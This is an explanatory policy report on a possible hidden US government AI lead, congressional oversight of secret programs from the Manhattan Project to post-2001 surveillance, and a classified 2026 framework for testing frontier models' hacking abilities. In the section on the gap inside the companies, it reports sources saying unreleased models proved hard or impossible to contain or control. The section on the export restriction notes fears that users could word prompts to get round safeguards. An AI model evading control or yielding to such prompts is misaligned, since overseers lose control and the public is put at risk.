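The data cover only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing power, and they come from public sources, so a classified cluster could be missing. Such a cluster could use the chips with no identifiable owner, or chips that the government rents under a classified contract.

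A secret laboratory would also have to recruit researchers from the few companies that know how to train frontier models, and colleagues would notice if a group of senior researchers left for jobs they could not discuss. The most striking results of 2026 came from people still working at these companies.

### Advantages at particular jobs

An agency can do some things better than any company without having a better general model. If the NSA gives Mythos what it already knows about a foreign network, such as stolen passwords and a map of the machines, Mythos may be better at breaking into that network. Anthropic can measure how well Mythos breaks into test networks, but it may never learn how well the NSA's version works against a Russian network. Agencies probably have this kind of advantage, but outsiders cannot easily judge its size.

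The evidence of an advantage in intelligence analysis is more mixed. Officials told the Times in May that AI was already helping agencies find intercepts that analysts had overlooked. But *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in September the NSA's cybersecurity chief still described faster analysis as a future development. The NSA has data that no one else can use, but it may not yet have the tools to use that data well.

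Codebreaking is the hardest case to judge. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken any encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The news "spooked" the NSA, and the administration asked the companies to pause the work.

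The NSA's alarm in 2026 is very weak evidence of whether it was ahead of the companies or behind them. Even if the agency already knew the same mathematics, it would have been alarmed, because a discovery by three companies could leak to China or lead everyone to replace the codes that the agency could read. In the 1970s, for example, the NSA wanted to keep secret an attack that it already understood.

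### Base rates and forecasts

The US government's record with earlier technologies gives a rough starting probability that it leads in AI. By one count, based on Anderson-Samways's list of important technologies from 1880 to 2023, the government controlled the development of about 7.7 out of 27.5, or 28%. The counts include fractions because several parties developed some of the technologies, such as the computer. The government was considered to control a technology if it could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying it.

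The government controlled 35% of the technologies developed during the world wars and the Cold War and 19% of the rest. It controlled 38% of the projects that would cost billions of dollars today, after adjusting for the size of the economy, and 24% of the cheaper ones. Frontier AI is expensive and the United States sees China as a rival, so someone could reasonably start with an estimate above 28%. But the government controlled three of only eight expensive projects, so reclassifying one would change that share to 25% or 50%.

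The best-known precedent, nuclear weapons, may also be misleading. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The Times article on the Pentagon's feuds similarly notes that only states had nuclear weapons in the early Cold War, whereas private companies build AI and sell it widely.

Participants in the forecasting workshop in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* estimated a 34% chance that a government-led project will build the first AI that greatly speeds up AI research. They discussed their initial estimates as a group and then revised them, but the estimates changed little. The six professional forecasters averaged 28% and the five policy experts averaged 40%.

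The participants also divided the 34% among five ways the government might do it:

| How the government would lead | Probability |
|---|---|
| It leads a consortium of laboratories | 14% |
| It hires a single private contractor | 9% |
| A government laboratory builds the system | 4% |
| It nationalizes a company partway through | 4% |
| It legally compels a company to build the system | 3% |

A government laboratory accounts for only about one-eighth of the total, though people who suspect a hidden lead often imagine one. Participants thought the government would prefer less coercive arrangements that let it draw on private-sector talent. On average, they gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control a government-led project. Multiplying this by the average chance of a government-led project gives about a 16% chance of a project controlled by those agencies, the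 kind most likely to be secret.

### An illustrative update

The 28% base rate can also serve as a starting estimate of the probability that a US agency now has a general-purpose model better than every company's, including the companies' unreleased models. This estimate is on the high side, because the government can control a technology without keeping it secret and because a secret program may not be ahead. The table therefore also shows the results of starting from 10%.

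The likelihood ratios are illustrative judgments. For example, a ratio of 1/4 for the NSA's efforts to keep Mythos means the NSA would be a quarter as likely to make those efforts if some agency had a better model as it would be if none did. The officials who argued for Mythos might not have known about a better model, so the ratio is not set lower.

| Evidence | Ratios favoring a hidden lead | Middle ratios | Ratios against a hidden lead |
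|---|---|---|---|
| Secret budgets and data | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Chip shortage at the CIA and NSA | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/10 |
| NSA's efforts to keep Mythos | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| Known chips and researchers are mostly at companies | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| **Result starting from 28%** | **21%** | **1.6%** | **0.08%** |
| **Result starting from 10%** | **7%** | **0.5%** | **0.02%** |

In the middle column, the initial odds are 28 to 72, or 0.39. Multiplying them by 1.5, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/3 gives odds of 0.016, or a probability of about 1.6%.

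This calculation treats the four pieces of evidence as independent, but they are not. The White House let the NSA keep Mythos partly to work around the chip shortage, since Mythos can run on older chips. Counting the shortage and the efforts to keep Mythos as a single piece of evidence with a ratio of 1/4 raises the middle result to about 5%.

The highest estimates assume that a secret program is so well isolated that the rest of the government behaves almost as if it did not exist. That is possible, and special access programs exist partly to provide that isolation. But explaining away every shortage and commercial contract as a cover story makes the theory impossible to test, as American analysts did with Iraq's rockets. A few percent seems a reasonable probability that the government has a better general model than the companies do. That estimate does not cover an advantage in hacking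 or codebreaking.

### The gap inside the companies

The gap between the companies' unreleased and public models is much better documented. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources on the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that internal tests had shown these models to be difficult or even impossible to contain or control. Most of the sources are anonymous, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is public evidence of what one unreleased model can do.

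People inside and outside the companies are now debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". An internal model would also be much harder for outsiders to judge, because they can test a public model themselves but would have to rely on leaks, company statements and the results the company chooses to publish for an internal one.

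The government could therefore get a secret frontier model by classifying a company's work rather than building a model itself. It would first need to own, control or commission that work, probably through a contract. If the company had already stopped releasing its best models, classifying the work would not remove any product from the market.

The encryption episode shows that companies and the government can already keep a shared secret for months without a formal takeover. According to VandeHei, they began discussing the problem privately in the summer. The secret came out in December, perhaps because at least three companies and two government bodies knew about it. People who leaked details of a classified contract would risk prosecution, so that kind of secret might last longer.

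### How large a national project could become

The government could also combine the companies' chips in one project. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimate that such a project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 40 times as much compute as the largest runs use today, if training compute has kept growing at its past rate.

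They assume that the United States spends as large a share of its economy on AI as it did on NASA at the peak of the Apollo program, about 0.8%, or $244 billion a year. If chips provide 30% more computing per dollar each year, three years of spending at that rate would buy enough chips for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. As a check, they also project Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gives about 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for roughly 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days.

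Berg and Ho estimate that these chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption. This is probably too low, because 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 22 gigawatts at the ratio of computing to power at xAI's Colossus 2. Berg and Ho acknowledge that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that developers would need time for smaller experiments before attempting a run that large.

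The estimate of 27 million H100-equivalents is for a hypothetical national project, not a predicted one, and it doesn't specify how secret the project would be. A project of this size could hardly be secret, because it would need 40% to 50% of the computing power likely to exist worldwide at the end of 2026. The government would have to buy most of the new supply of chips or take chips from the companies, which would cut off millions of customers. Officials might still keep the model's abilities secret.

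### Signs of a government takeover

If the government classified one company's next model, the signs would be much harder to recognize. Most of them also have ordinary explanations:

| Sign | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|
| A company keeps training larger models but stops releasing them | It considers them unsafe |
| Foreign employees lose access to a model | Export controls |
| Senior researchers suddenly stop discussing their work | Trade secrets |
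| Customers lose computing capacity | A shortage of chips |
| The government orders suppliers to give one AI project priority for chips or power | An emergency unrelated to secret AI |
| Intelligence officials take over AI policy | Civilian departments lack technical staff |
| The government decides when training starts and stops, and takes the finished model | None |

Some of these signs have already appeared. In June the government briefly barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's most advanced model, even engineers who had helped build it. In the spring, Anthropic sometimes limited use of Claude at peak hours, but high demand is enough to explain that.

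Intelligence officials have also gained influence over AI policy. In May the White House and the Commerce Department disagreed over a proposal to put an AI evaluation center within the intelligence community. In October President Donald Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). But the task force also includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office, so it looks more like a group for coordinating policy than one for managing a secret project.

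Public arguments about nationalization are even weaker evidence, because people would make them whether or not officials had a secret plan. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the government to take over the companies, while the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control.

The last sign in the table is the most informative, and it matches the workshop's definition of a government-led project. The administration's request to pause work on encryption comes close to a government decision about what companies may develop. But it was a request, and VandeHei could not determine whether every company complied.

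## How Congress oversees secret weapons and intelligence programs

If the government classified a company's best AI model, members of Congress would be among the few people outside the executive branch and the company who could lawfully demand to know about it. They could also refuse to fund it. Congress has faced this situation before, with atomic weapons and secret intelligence programs. Members who learned of those programs often could not judge them, because they had no documents to check or no expert to ask.

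### Paying for the atomic bomb

During the Second World War, Congress paid for the Manhattan Project while almost none of its members knew what it was. *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010) names seven of the 531 members (about 1.3%) who did: House Speaker Sam Rayburn, the majority and minority leaders of both houses, and the two senior members of the Senate subcommittee on military appropriations.

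At first the War Department funded the Manhattan Project with money Congress had appropriated for other purposes. By 1944 it needed more, so Secretary of War Henry Stimson and a few colleagues told congressional leaders about the atomic bomb and its cost. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later said that the department told House Speaker Sam Rayburn in advance where each request would appear in the spending bill, and that House leaders told a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question those items. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the reporter Catie Edmondson, puts the 1944 sum at $800 million, listed under "expediting production". Edmondson searched the floor debates and found nobody who had asked about it. By the end of 1946 the project had spent $2.19 billion.

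Many more members knew that a huge secret project existed. Robert Patterson (1945), Stimson's deputy, told him in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that the project employed 120,000 people and that members were hearing rumors of waste from constituents. Patterson had just asked a House subcommittee for more money. He told it that the project was vital to winning the war and had cost $1.2 billion so far, and he declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee raised no objection.

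Senator Harry Truman led a committee that investigated waste in war production. Pry writes that Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to drop his inquiry into the Manhattan Project until after the war. The committee also decided to visit the project's site near Pasco, Washington, but Patterson records that the War Department refused. Truman learned what the project was only when he became president.

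Albert Engel, a Republican on the House subcommittee for military appropriations, toured military sites at his own expense and became suspicious when officials kept him out of Oak Ridge, Tennessee. By February 1945 he was threatening to demand an investigation. Two friendlier colleagues urged Patterson to show Engel roughly how much had gone to land, roads, housing and factories. Patterson recommended doing so because he thought it would satisfy Engel for the time being. According to Edmondson, Engel and a few others visited Oak Ridge after President Franklin Roosevelt's death.

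The cost breakdown was a sensible compromise. An auditor can tell whether a housing contract is overpriced without knowing what the residents are building, and the same would be true of a secret data center. But the breakdown could not have shown Engel whether the project would work or was worth the money. Even the leaders who knew the project's purpose relied mostly on trust. Vannevar Bush, who had helped direct the research, wrote in 1949 that Congress had put billions into the bomb because its leaders trusted Stimson and other members trusted those leaders.

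The secrecy around the Manhattan Project kept Germany and Japan from learning about the atomic bomb, but it did not stop Soviet spies. As a result, Soviet leaders knew more about the bomb than nearly all members of Congress did.

### A committee with its own experts

In 1946 Congress put a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of atomic weapons and power, and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) reports that scholars consider the Joint Committee one of the most powerful committees in congressional history. It had nine members from each house and controlled almost all atomic legislation.

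By law, the commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and required every other agency to answer the committee's questions on the subject. The committee insisted on getting information early enough to influence pending decisions.

The committee also had people who could understand the answers it received. Its staff averaged about 20 when the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks, and it could hire technical consultants or borrow experts from the agencies. Members could serve indefinitely and build up knowledge. By contrast, today's House Intelligence Committee has an eight-year limit on service, which the Congressional Research Service (2018) warns may prevent members from developing deep expertise.

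From 1951, the Atomic Energy Commission had to submit certain decisions, such as sharing atomic data with another country, to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for 30 days, which gave the committee time to block them. A new committee could not have the same power, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not veto executive actions in this way. Observers credit the joint committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and with saving the *Nautilus* submarine project from hostile Navy officials.

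The joint committee guarded its information from the rest of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out only after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

Symington was also shocked by how close the committee was to the programs it oversaw, especially the Navy's nuclear submarines. One member, Craig Hosmer, had complained in 1960 that nobody was sure which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission. Most members wanted to expand nuclear power, and by the 1970s critics thought this made them neglect its safety. The advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry" in 1976, and Congress abolished the committee the next year. The U.S. Code's *Information and assistance to Congressional committees*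 now requires the secretary of energy to keep the ordinary committees with jurisdiction "fully and currently informed".

The joint committee's experts enabled it to understand the program but did not make it skeptical. Its lack of skepticism was a bigger problem because no other committee had the information to check its conclusions. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission suggested a similar joint committee for intelligence, but Congress kept a separate committee in each house.

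### What the law requires today

The rules for notifying Congress depend on which agency runs a secret program and what the program does.

| Type of program | Who receives notice | When | Limit on starting or spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department special access program | Armed Services and Appropriations Committees of both houses | Before it starts | 30-day wait after notice |
| Controlled access program | Intelligence and Appropriations Committees of both houses, and four party leaders | Before its creation | No spending before notice |
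| Covert action | Intelligence committees, or only the Gang of Eight | Normally before it starts | No spending without the president's written approval |
| Similar program at an agency that other statutes don't cover | Four party leaders | Before it starts | 30-day wait, and no spending before a briefing |

The U.S. Code also requires the secretary of defense to send Congress two reports on special access programs each year. The first, due by 1 February, justifies each new program and identifies existing programs that resemble it. The second, due by 1 March, gives every program's description, milestones and costs, including estimates for the next four years. According to an editorial note in the Code, a 2016 law ended both reports after 2021. But the text requiring them was still in the Code in August 2026, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon must still send them. The note does not affect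 the 30-day wait.

The secretary can waive these reporting requirements for a particular program if including the information would harm national security. He must then give the information and his reasons to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee, which means at most 12 people, including the leaders of the defense appropriations subcommittees. Under the statute, he cannot waive the 30-day notice, but the statute does not specify how much the notice must reveal.

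The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* is stricter in some ways. An intelligence agency must notify Congress before it creates a program or even a compartment within one. It cannot spend intelligence funds on any created since December 2024 until it has given that notice. The director of national intelligence must brief the committees and party leaders on every program at least twice a year, and whenever one of them asks. With narrow exceptions, an agency must also notify Congress before it moves a capability out of a controlled access program. Otherwise it could hide the capability from the intelligence committees by transferring it to a Pentagon special access program.

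Covert action has its own rules because it involves acting abroad, not just building or learning something. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines it as an attempt to influence conditions in another country while hiding the American role. The president must approve each covert action in a written "finding" and normally report it to both intelligence committees before it begins. The Congressional Research Service (2019) notes that these requirements cover covert actions that use cyber capabilities.

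In extraordinary circumstances, the president may report a covert action finding only to the Gang of Eight, which consists of the party leaders of both houses and the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees. He must give them written reasons for limiting the report. He must still tell the other committee members that the finding exists and describe it in general terms. Every 180 days, he must either show the finding to all committee members or explain to the eight why he still cannot. If he gives no advance notice of a covert action, he must fully inform both committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

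The definition of covert action excludes intelligence gathering and traditional military activities. The 2018 Congressional Research Service report raises the concern that the Pentagon has avoided stricter oversight by treating some secret operations as preparation for military action. For ordinary intelligence work, agencies must keep the full intelligence committees informed and give them any material they request, but only "to the extent consistent with due regard" for protecting secrets. Agencies and committees can disagree about how much that phrase lets officials withhold.

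### What members can do with a briefing

The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013) reports critics' complaint that members of the Gang of Eight cannot take notes, bring staff, or discuss what they hear with their committee colleagues. The covert action statute does not forbid notes or staff. The senators who sponsored the Gang of Eight provision in 1980 expected the eight to decide when to tell the full committees, under procedures the committees would write. According to members who took part, the executive branch insisted on the current procedures.

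Staff have more access to special access programs. The Air Force's 2017 policy allows the committees' staff directors access even to waived programs. They can help members prepare questions, but a director whose committee covers every kind of weapon may know little about machine learning.

Congress can cut off funding for a covert action, though no single member can veto one. The CIA usually starts a covert action with money from a reserve fund that Congress refills each year. The Gang of Eight could urge the intelligence committees not to refill it, but to persuade the committees, they would have to tell them about the operation.

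Full committees have more power. In 2008 the House Intelligence Committee proposed to withhold three-quarters of the money for covert action until officials had briefed every committee member on all covert action, according to FAS's *HPSCI*. Congress can also give secret orders in the classified annexes to its intelligence bills. FAS describes an annex in which Senator Dianne Feinstein discouraged the government from moving the CIA's drone program to the Pentagon, though outsiders couldn't tell this from the published bill.

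### Inspectors general and auditors

Officials inside the executive branch can often see more than members of Congress. FAS's *DoD* (2017) describes a directive that gives the Defense Department's senior intelligence oversight official "complete and unrestricted access" to the department's intelligence work, including special access programs. This official reviews allegations of improper activity. The department must also notify congressional committees of events that could erode public trust. FAS added that outsiders had difficulty telling how well the system worked.

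Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct within their own agencies, have exposed serious abuses. In 2008, for example, the Justice Department's inspector general documented abusive interrogations by military and intelligence personnel. But an inspector general usually checks whether an agency followed the rules. If no rule specifies how reliable a secret AI model must be, an inspector general might find that everyone followed procedure even though the model often fails.

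The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, is more independent because it does not answer to the executive branch. Its authority over intelligence agencies has been uncertain, and the Congressional Research Service (2007) lists long-standing proposals to clarify and expand it, particularly at the CIA. Congress can avoid some of this uncertainty by ordering a particular audit, as it did in a classified annex for 2014 that directed the GAO to look for duplication among the intelligence agencies. For an AI program, the GAO could check whether the chips arrived and what they cost, but it would need specialists to evaluate the model.

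### The surveillance briefings after 2001

After the September 11 attacks, the NSA began intercepting without warrants the international calls and emails of people in the United States whom it suspected of links to al-Qaeda. The Bush administration told only a small group of congressional leaders. Other members learned about the program when the New York Times revealed it in December 2005.

Senator Jay Rockefeller became the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2003. On 17 July, he attended a briefing with Vice President Dick Cheney, the directors of the CIA and NSA, the committee's Republican chair, Pat Roberts, and their House counterparts. Emptywheel's *Jane Harman v Jello Jay Compare and Contrast* (2008) reproduces the handwritten letter he then sent Cheney. Rockefeller wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff or counsel,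 so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also objected that she could not consult aides.

When Rockefeller released the letter, Roberts said he was "puzzled" by it and disputed that Rockefeller had been deeply concerned at the time (The Washington Times, 2005). The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'* reports that Cheney later called it "a bit of a CYA letter" and insisted that nobody in the briefings had objected. Cheney also considered the program one of the great intelligence successes of the past century.

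Even if Cheney was right that no member objected in the room, the members' silence is weak evidence that they approved, because a member who did not understand the program well enough to judge it might also have stayed silent. Rockefeller's letter, written the same day, is better evidence of what he thought.

Rockefeller could still have appealed to the president or to his party's leaders, and defenders of narrow briefings argue that members can also use the budget to stop a program they oppose. But he would have needed a majority to cut the program's funding, and he was not allowed to tell most of his colleagues what they would be voting on.

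The law also probably did not allow such a narrow briefing. The Gang of Eight provision applies to covert action, which by definition excludes activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence. The general rule for intelligence gathering requires agencies to inform the full committees. The administration could point to the exception for protecting sensitive secrets, but that exception does not mention a smaller group of members.

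Some members of the president's party also objected. Arlen Specter (2006), the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote publicly to Cheney in June 2006 that the administration's position denigrated Congress's constitutional authority.

### What documents added in the interrogation study

The CIA also briefed only a few members of Congress when it began secretly detaining terrorism suspects, some of whom it waterboarded. *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller's Service on the Senate Select Committee* (Adler, Ekberg and colleagues, 2014) records that most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee did not know about the surveillance or interrogation programs before they came to light. The CIA did not brief the full committee on its interrogations until September 2006, on the day President George W. Bush publicly acknowledged the secret prisons.

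In March 2009 the committee voted 14–1 to investigate. This time its staff could read the CIA's own records, and they reviewed more than six million pages of cables, emails and other documents. They compared what the CIA had told officials about 20 supposed successes with what its officers had written at the time, and concluded that the claims were wrong in fundamental respects. Briefings could not have exposed these errors, because the briefers were making the same claims.

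The committee still depended on the CIA. Its staff had to read the records in a building that the agency controlled. CIA officers also searched computer files set aside for the staff, a search that the CIA's inspector general later found improper. Former CIA directors criticized the study because the staff had not interviewed any of the officers involved, whose explanations might have changed how the staff interpreted the documents. The CIA also disputed many of the conclusions.

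The staff took almost four years to finish a study of more than 6,700 pages, and the committee released a redacted summary two years later. The government had ended the program before the investigation began. An AI program would change much more during a study that long. If the computing used to train the largest models keeps growing fivefold a year, it would grow about 600-fold in four years.

Documents could still help Congress oversee AI. Developers keep logs of training runs, test results and failures, so a committee could compare what officials claim about a model with what engineers recorded when they tested it. The committee would need to request those records while the model was in use, and have staff who could understand them.

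### Following a classified AI program through Congress

Suppose the NSA gets a copy of a company's unreleased model, trains it further on intercepted messages, and uses it to break into foreign networks. The NSA is an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, so several reporting rules could apply at different times.

| What the government does | Notice required | What members might not understand |
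|---|---|---|
| Buys the model under an existing classified contract | General duty to inform the intelligence committees | How the secret data changes the model |
| Creates a controlled access program for it | Notice before creation, then briefings at least twice a year | Whether tests resemble real operations |
| Moves it to a new Defense Department special access program | Notice of the transfer, and 30 days' notice to the defense committees | Whether a good spying tool is a safe weapon |
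| Secretly uses it to damage a foreign power grid | A finding, possibly shown only to the Gang of Eight, unless the operation counts as a traditional military activity | How likely the damage is to spread |
| Replaces it with a much stronger model in the same program | No separate notice clearly required | Whether old safeguards still work |

The last row shows the largest gap. Agencies must report when they create a program, spend money on it or begin a covert action, but none of these requirements depends on how capable a model is. The director of national intelligence must justify any "substantial modification" of a controlled access program in an annual report, but the statute does not define the term. An agency could treat a new model as a routine software update, even if the model can do things the old one could not.

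This gap can also keep secret test results from Congress. An agency that tests a public model and classifies the findings may not have created a new program. An intelligence agency would still have its general duty to inform the committees, but an official could decide that one alarming result was not significant enough to report.

Placing the program in a different agency would change who in Congress hears about it. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs* requires the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, to send the defense committees a separate annual report. If the president instead put the program in an agency with no such requirement, the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* would require notice only to the majority and minority leaders of the Senate,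 the speaker of the House and the House minority leader, none of whom needs to sit on the intelligence or defense committees.

Members would learn much more about the program's cost than about its abilities. The required report on a special access program includes a "brief description", milestones and several years of spending, but not test results. Briefings on controlled access programs must document whether each program met its requirements, which is closer to a test of performance, but officials set those requirements.

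An accurate figure can also mislead a member who has no technical adviser. Suppose officials report that the model classifies computers as military or civilian with 99% accuracy. If only 1% of the computers it examines are military, half of those it labels as military will be civilian. A statistician on the staff would ask how common military computers are, but a senator who hears the figure in a closed room, without notes or staff, might not think to.

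The intelligence committees could request the underlying test records, since the law entitles them to material about intelligence activities. The defense committees could make detailed records a condition of funding. Either group would have to know what records exist. The joint atomic committee's 20 staff members were valuable largely because they could tell the committee what to request.

### The case for telling only a few members

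The executive branch's best argument for narrow briefings is that a leak can ruin an operation or get people killed. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter told neither intelligence committee in advance about the mission to rescue American hostages in Iran. Most members reportedly understood his reasons, but Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents could tell a smaller group so that at least someone in Congress would know. Congress created the Gang of Eight procedure that year. Its supporters can argue that it gave Congress more information, because a president who had to choose between telling both full committees and telling no one might tell no one.

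Critics reply that presidents have used the procedure too often and told the eight members too little. In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee tried to let the committees rather than the president decide when to restrict a briefing. The Obama administration threatened a veto, and the two sides settled on the requirement for written reasons and the 180-day review. These make it harder to keep a briefing restricted but leave the decision to the president.

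An extra briefing adds less to the risk of a leak when more people already know the secret. Suppose each person has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it. If 20 people know about an operation, telling 40 members of Congress raises the chance of a leak from 2% to 5.8%. If 1,000 people know, telling the same 40 raises it from 63.2% to 64.7%. Politicians may be more likely to leak than engineers. Congressional sources told Edmondson that a member today would want the publicity, though she thinks senior members of the sensitive committees tend to keep secrets.

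Secrecy can also harm the program it protects. In 2008 the House Intelligence Committee complained that "excessive classification" of a national cybersecurity initiative was preventing the cooperation with industry that the initiative needed. The Senate Armed Services Committee had reached a similar view. A classified AI program would depend on companies at least as much as that initiative did.

Briefing only a few members of Congress is easy to justify for a rescue mission that a few people plan and that ends within days. It is much harder to justify for an AI program that runs for years and employs hundreds of people at a company and several agencies. When Congress revised the covert action law in 1991, its negotiators wrote that they expected the executive branch to restrict knowledge among its own officials as tightly as it did in Congress, which would hardly be possible for a large AI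 program.

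## The secret US framework for testing frontier models, 2026

Most of the programs that Congress struggles to oversee are secret because of what the government itself builds or does. In 2026 the government also began to classify how it tests commercial AI models. In June President Donald Trump ordered agencies to create secret tests of how well these models can hack, and in August the White House decided not to publish the rules for reviewing them. The government has good reasons to hide the test questions and weaker reasons to hide which models need a review, and it has given almost no reasons for hiding the procedure.

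### What the executive order created

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Section 3 directed the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to set up a review process within 60 days (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

The agencies first had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, which could mean choosing the threshold or applying it to each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and objects that no outside expert could catch the director's errors. The agencies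 share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its own model's results.

A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

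The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, not the public. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long partners may have exclusive access to the model. A company could give the government access on 1 March, give its partners access on 31 March, and release the model to the public months later. A company that uses a model only internally has no release date to count back from, so it might never have to decide whether to submit the model.

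Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. Agencies therefore cannot use section 3 as the legal basis for requiring a license, but section 5 preserves whatever powers they have under other laws. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under the order if it thought the NSA had misjudged its model.

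### Restrictions before the tests were ready

The government used one of those other powers ten days later. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a secret letter ordering it to deny all foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. The public learned the details when Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

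A Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS that officials feared users could word their prompts to get around Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks and bioweapons. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the warning apparently came from Amazon, and the decision did not rest on formal tests or agreed thresholds. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that Commerce acted before the agencies could have introduced the classified tests.

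The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" notice, with which it privately tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States. But someone who sends Fable a question sees only the answer, not the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service that its export rules do not cover.

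Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it very many questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules on showing technology to foreigners exclude that version. The letter also cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, although the letter's restriction applied to foreigners from every country. One company challenged the restriction in court on 23 June. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, until 1 July.

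While it was still in force, two White House offices, the national cyber director's and the one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI released a limited preview on 26 June and told customers that it was doing so at the government's request. By 8 July the administration had approved a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

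The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the treatment of Anthropic left the framework voluntary "in name only". OpenAI had a reason to agree to a limited launch, because it had just watched a competitor lose its two best products overnight. But it was already discussing the model with officials and might have agreed without the threat, so the timing alone does not prove coercion. Still, Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news", which suggests that OpenAI would not have chosen it.

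A developer could not have predicted either intervention from section 3. The section gives the Commerce Department and the heads of the two White House offices only consulting roles, but they were the ones who restricted the models.

### An unclassified document that few people have read

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The order classifies the tests but not the framework, so many observers expected to read it. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

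The next day officials went through the document with a group of companies and told them that the White House would not publish it. Officials also said they would hold a public event that month to promote the framework, according to Semafor. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the final version, so the companies have to rely largely on memory.

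Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people at those meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in August that the framework covers closed models (those available only through the developer's or its partners' services) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part and encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

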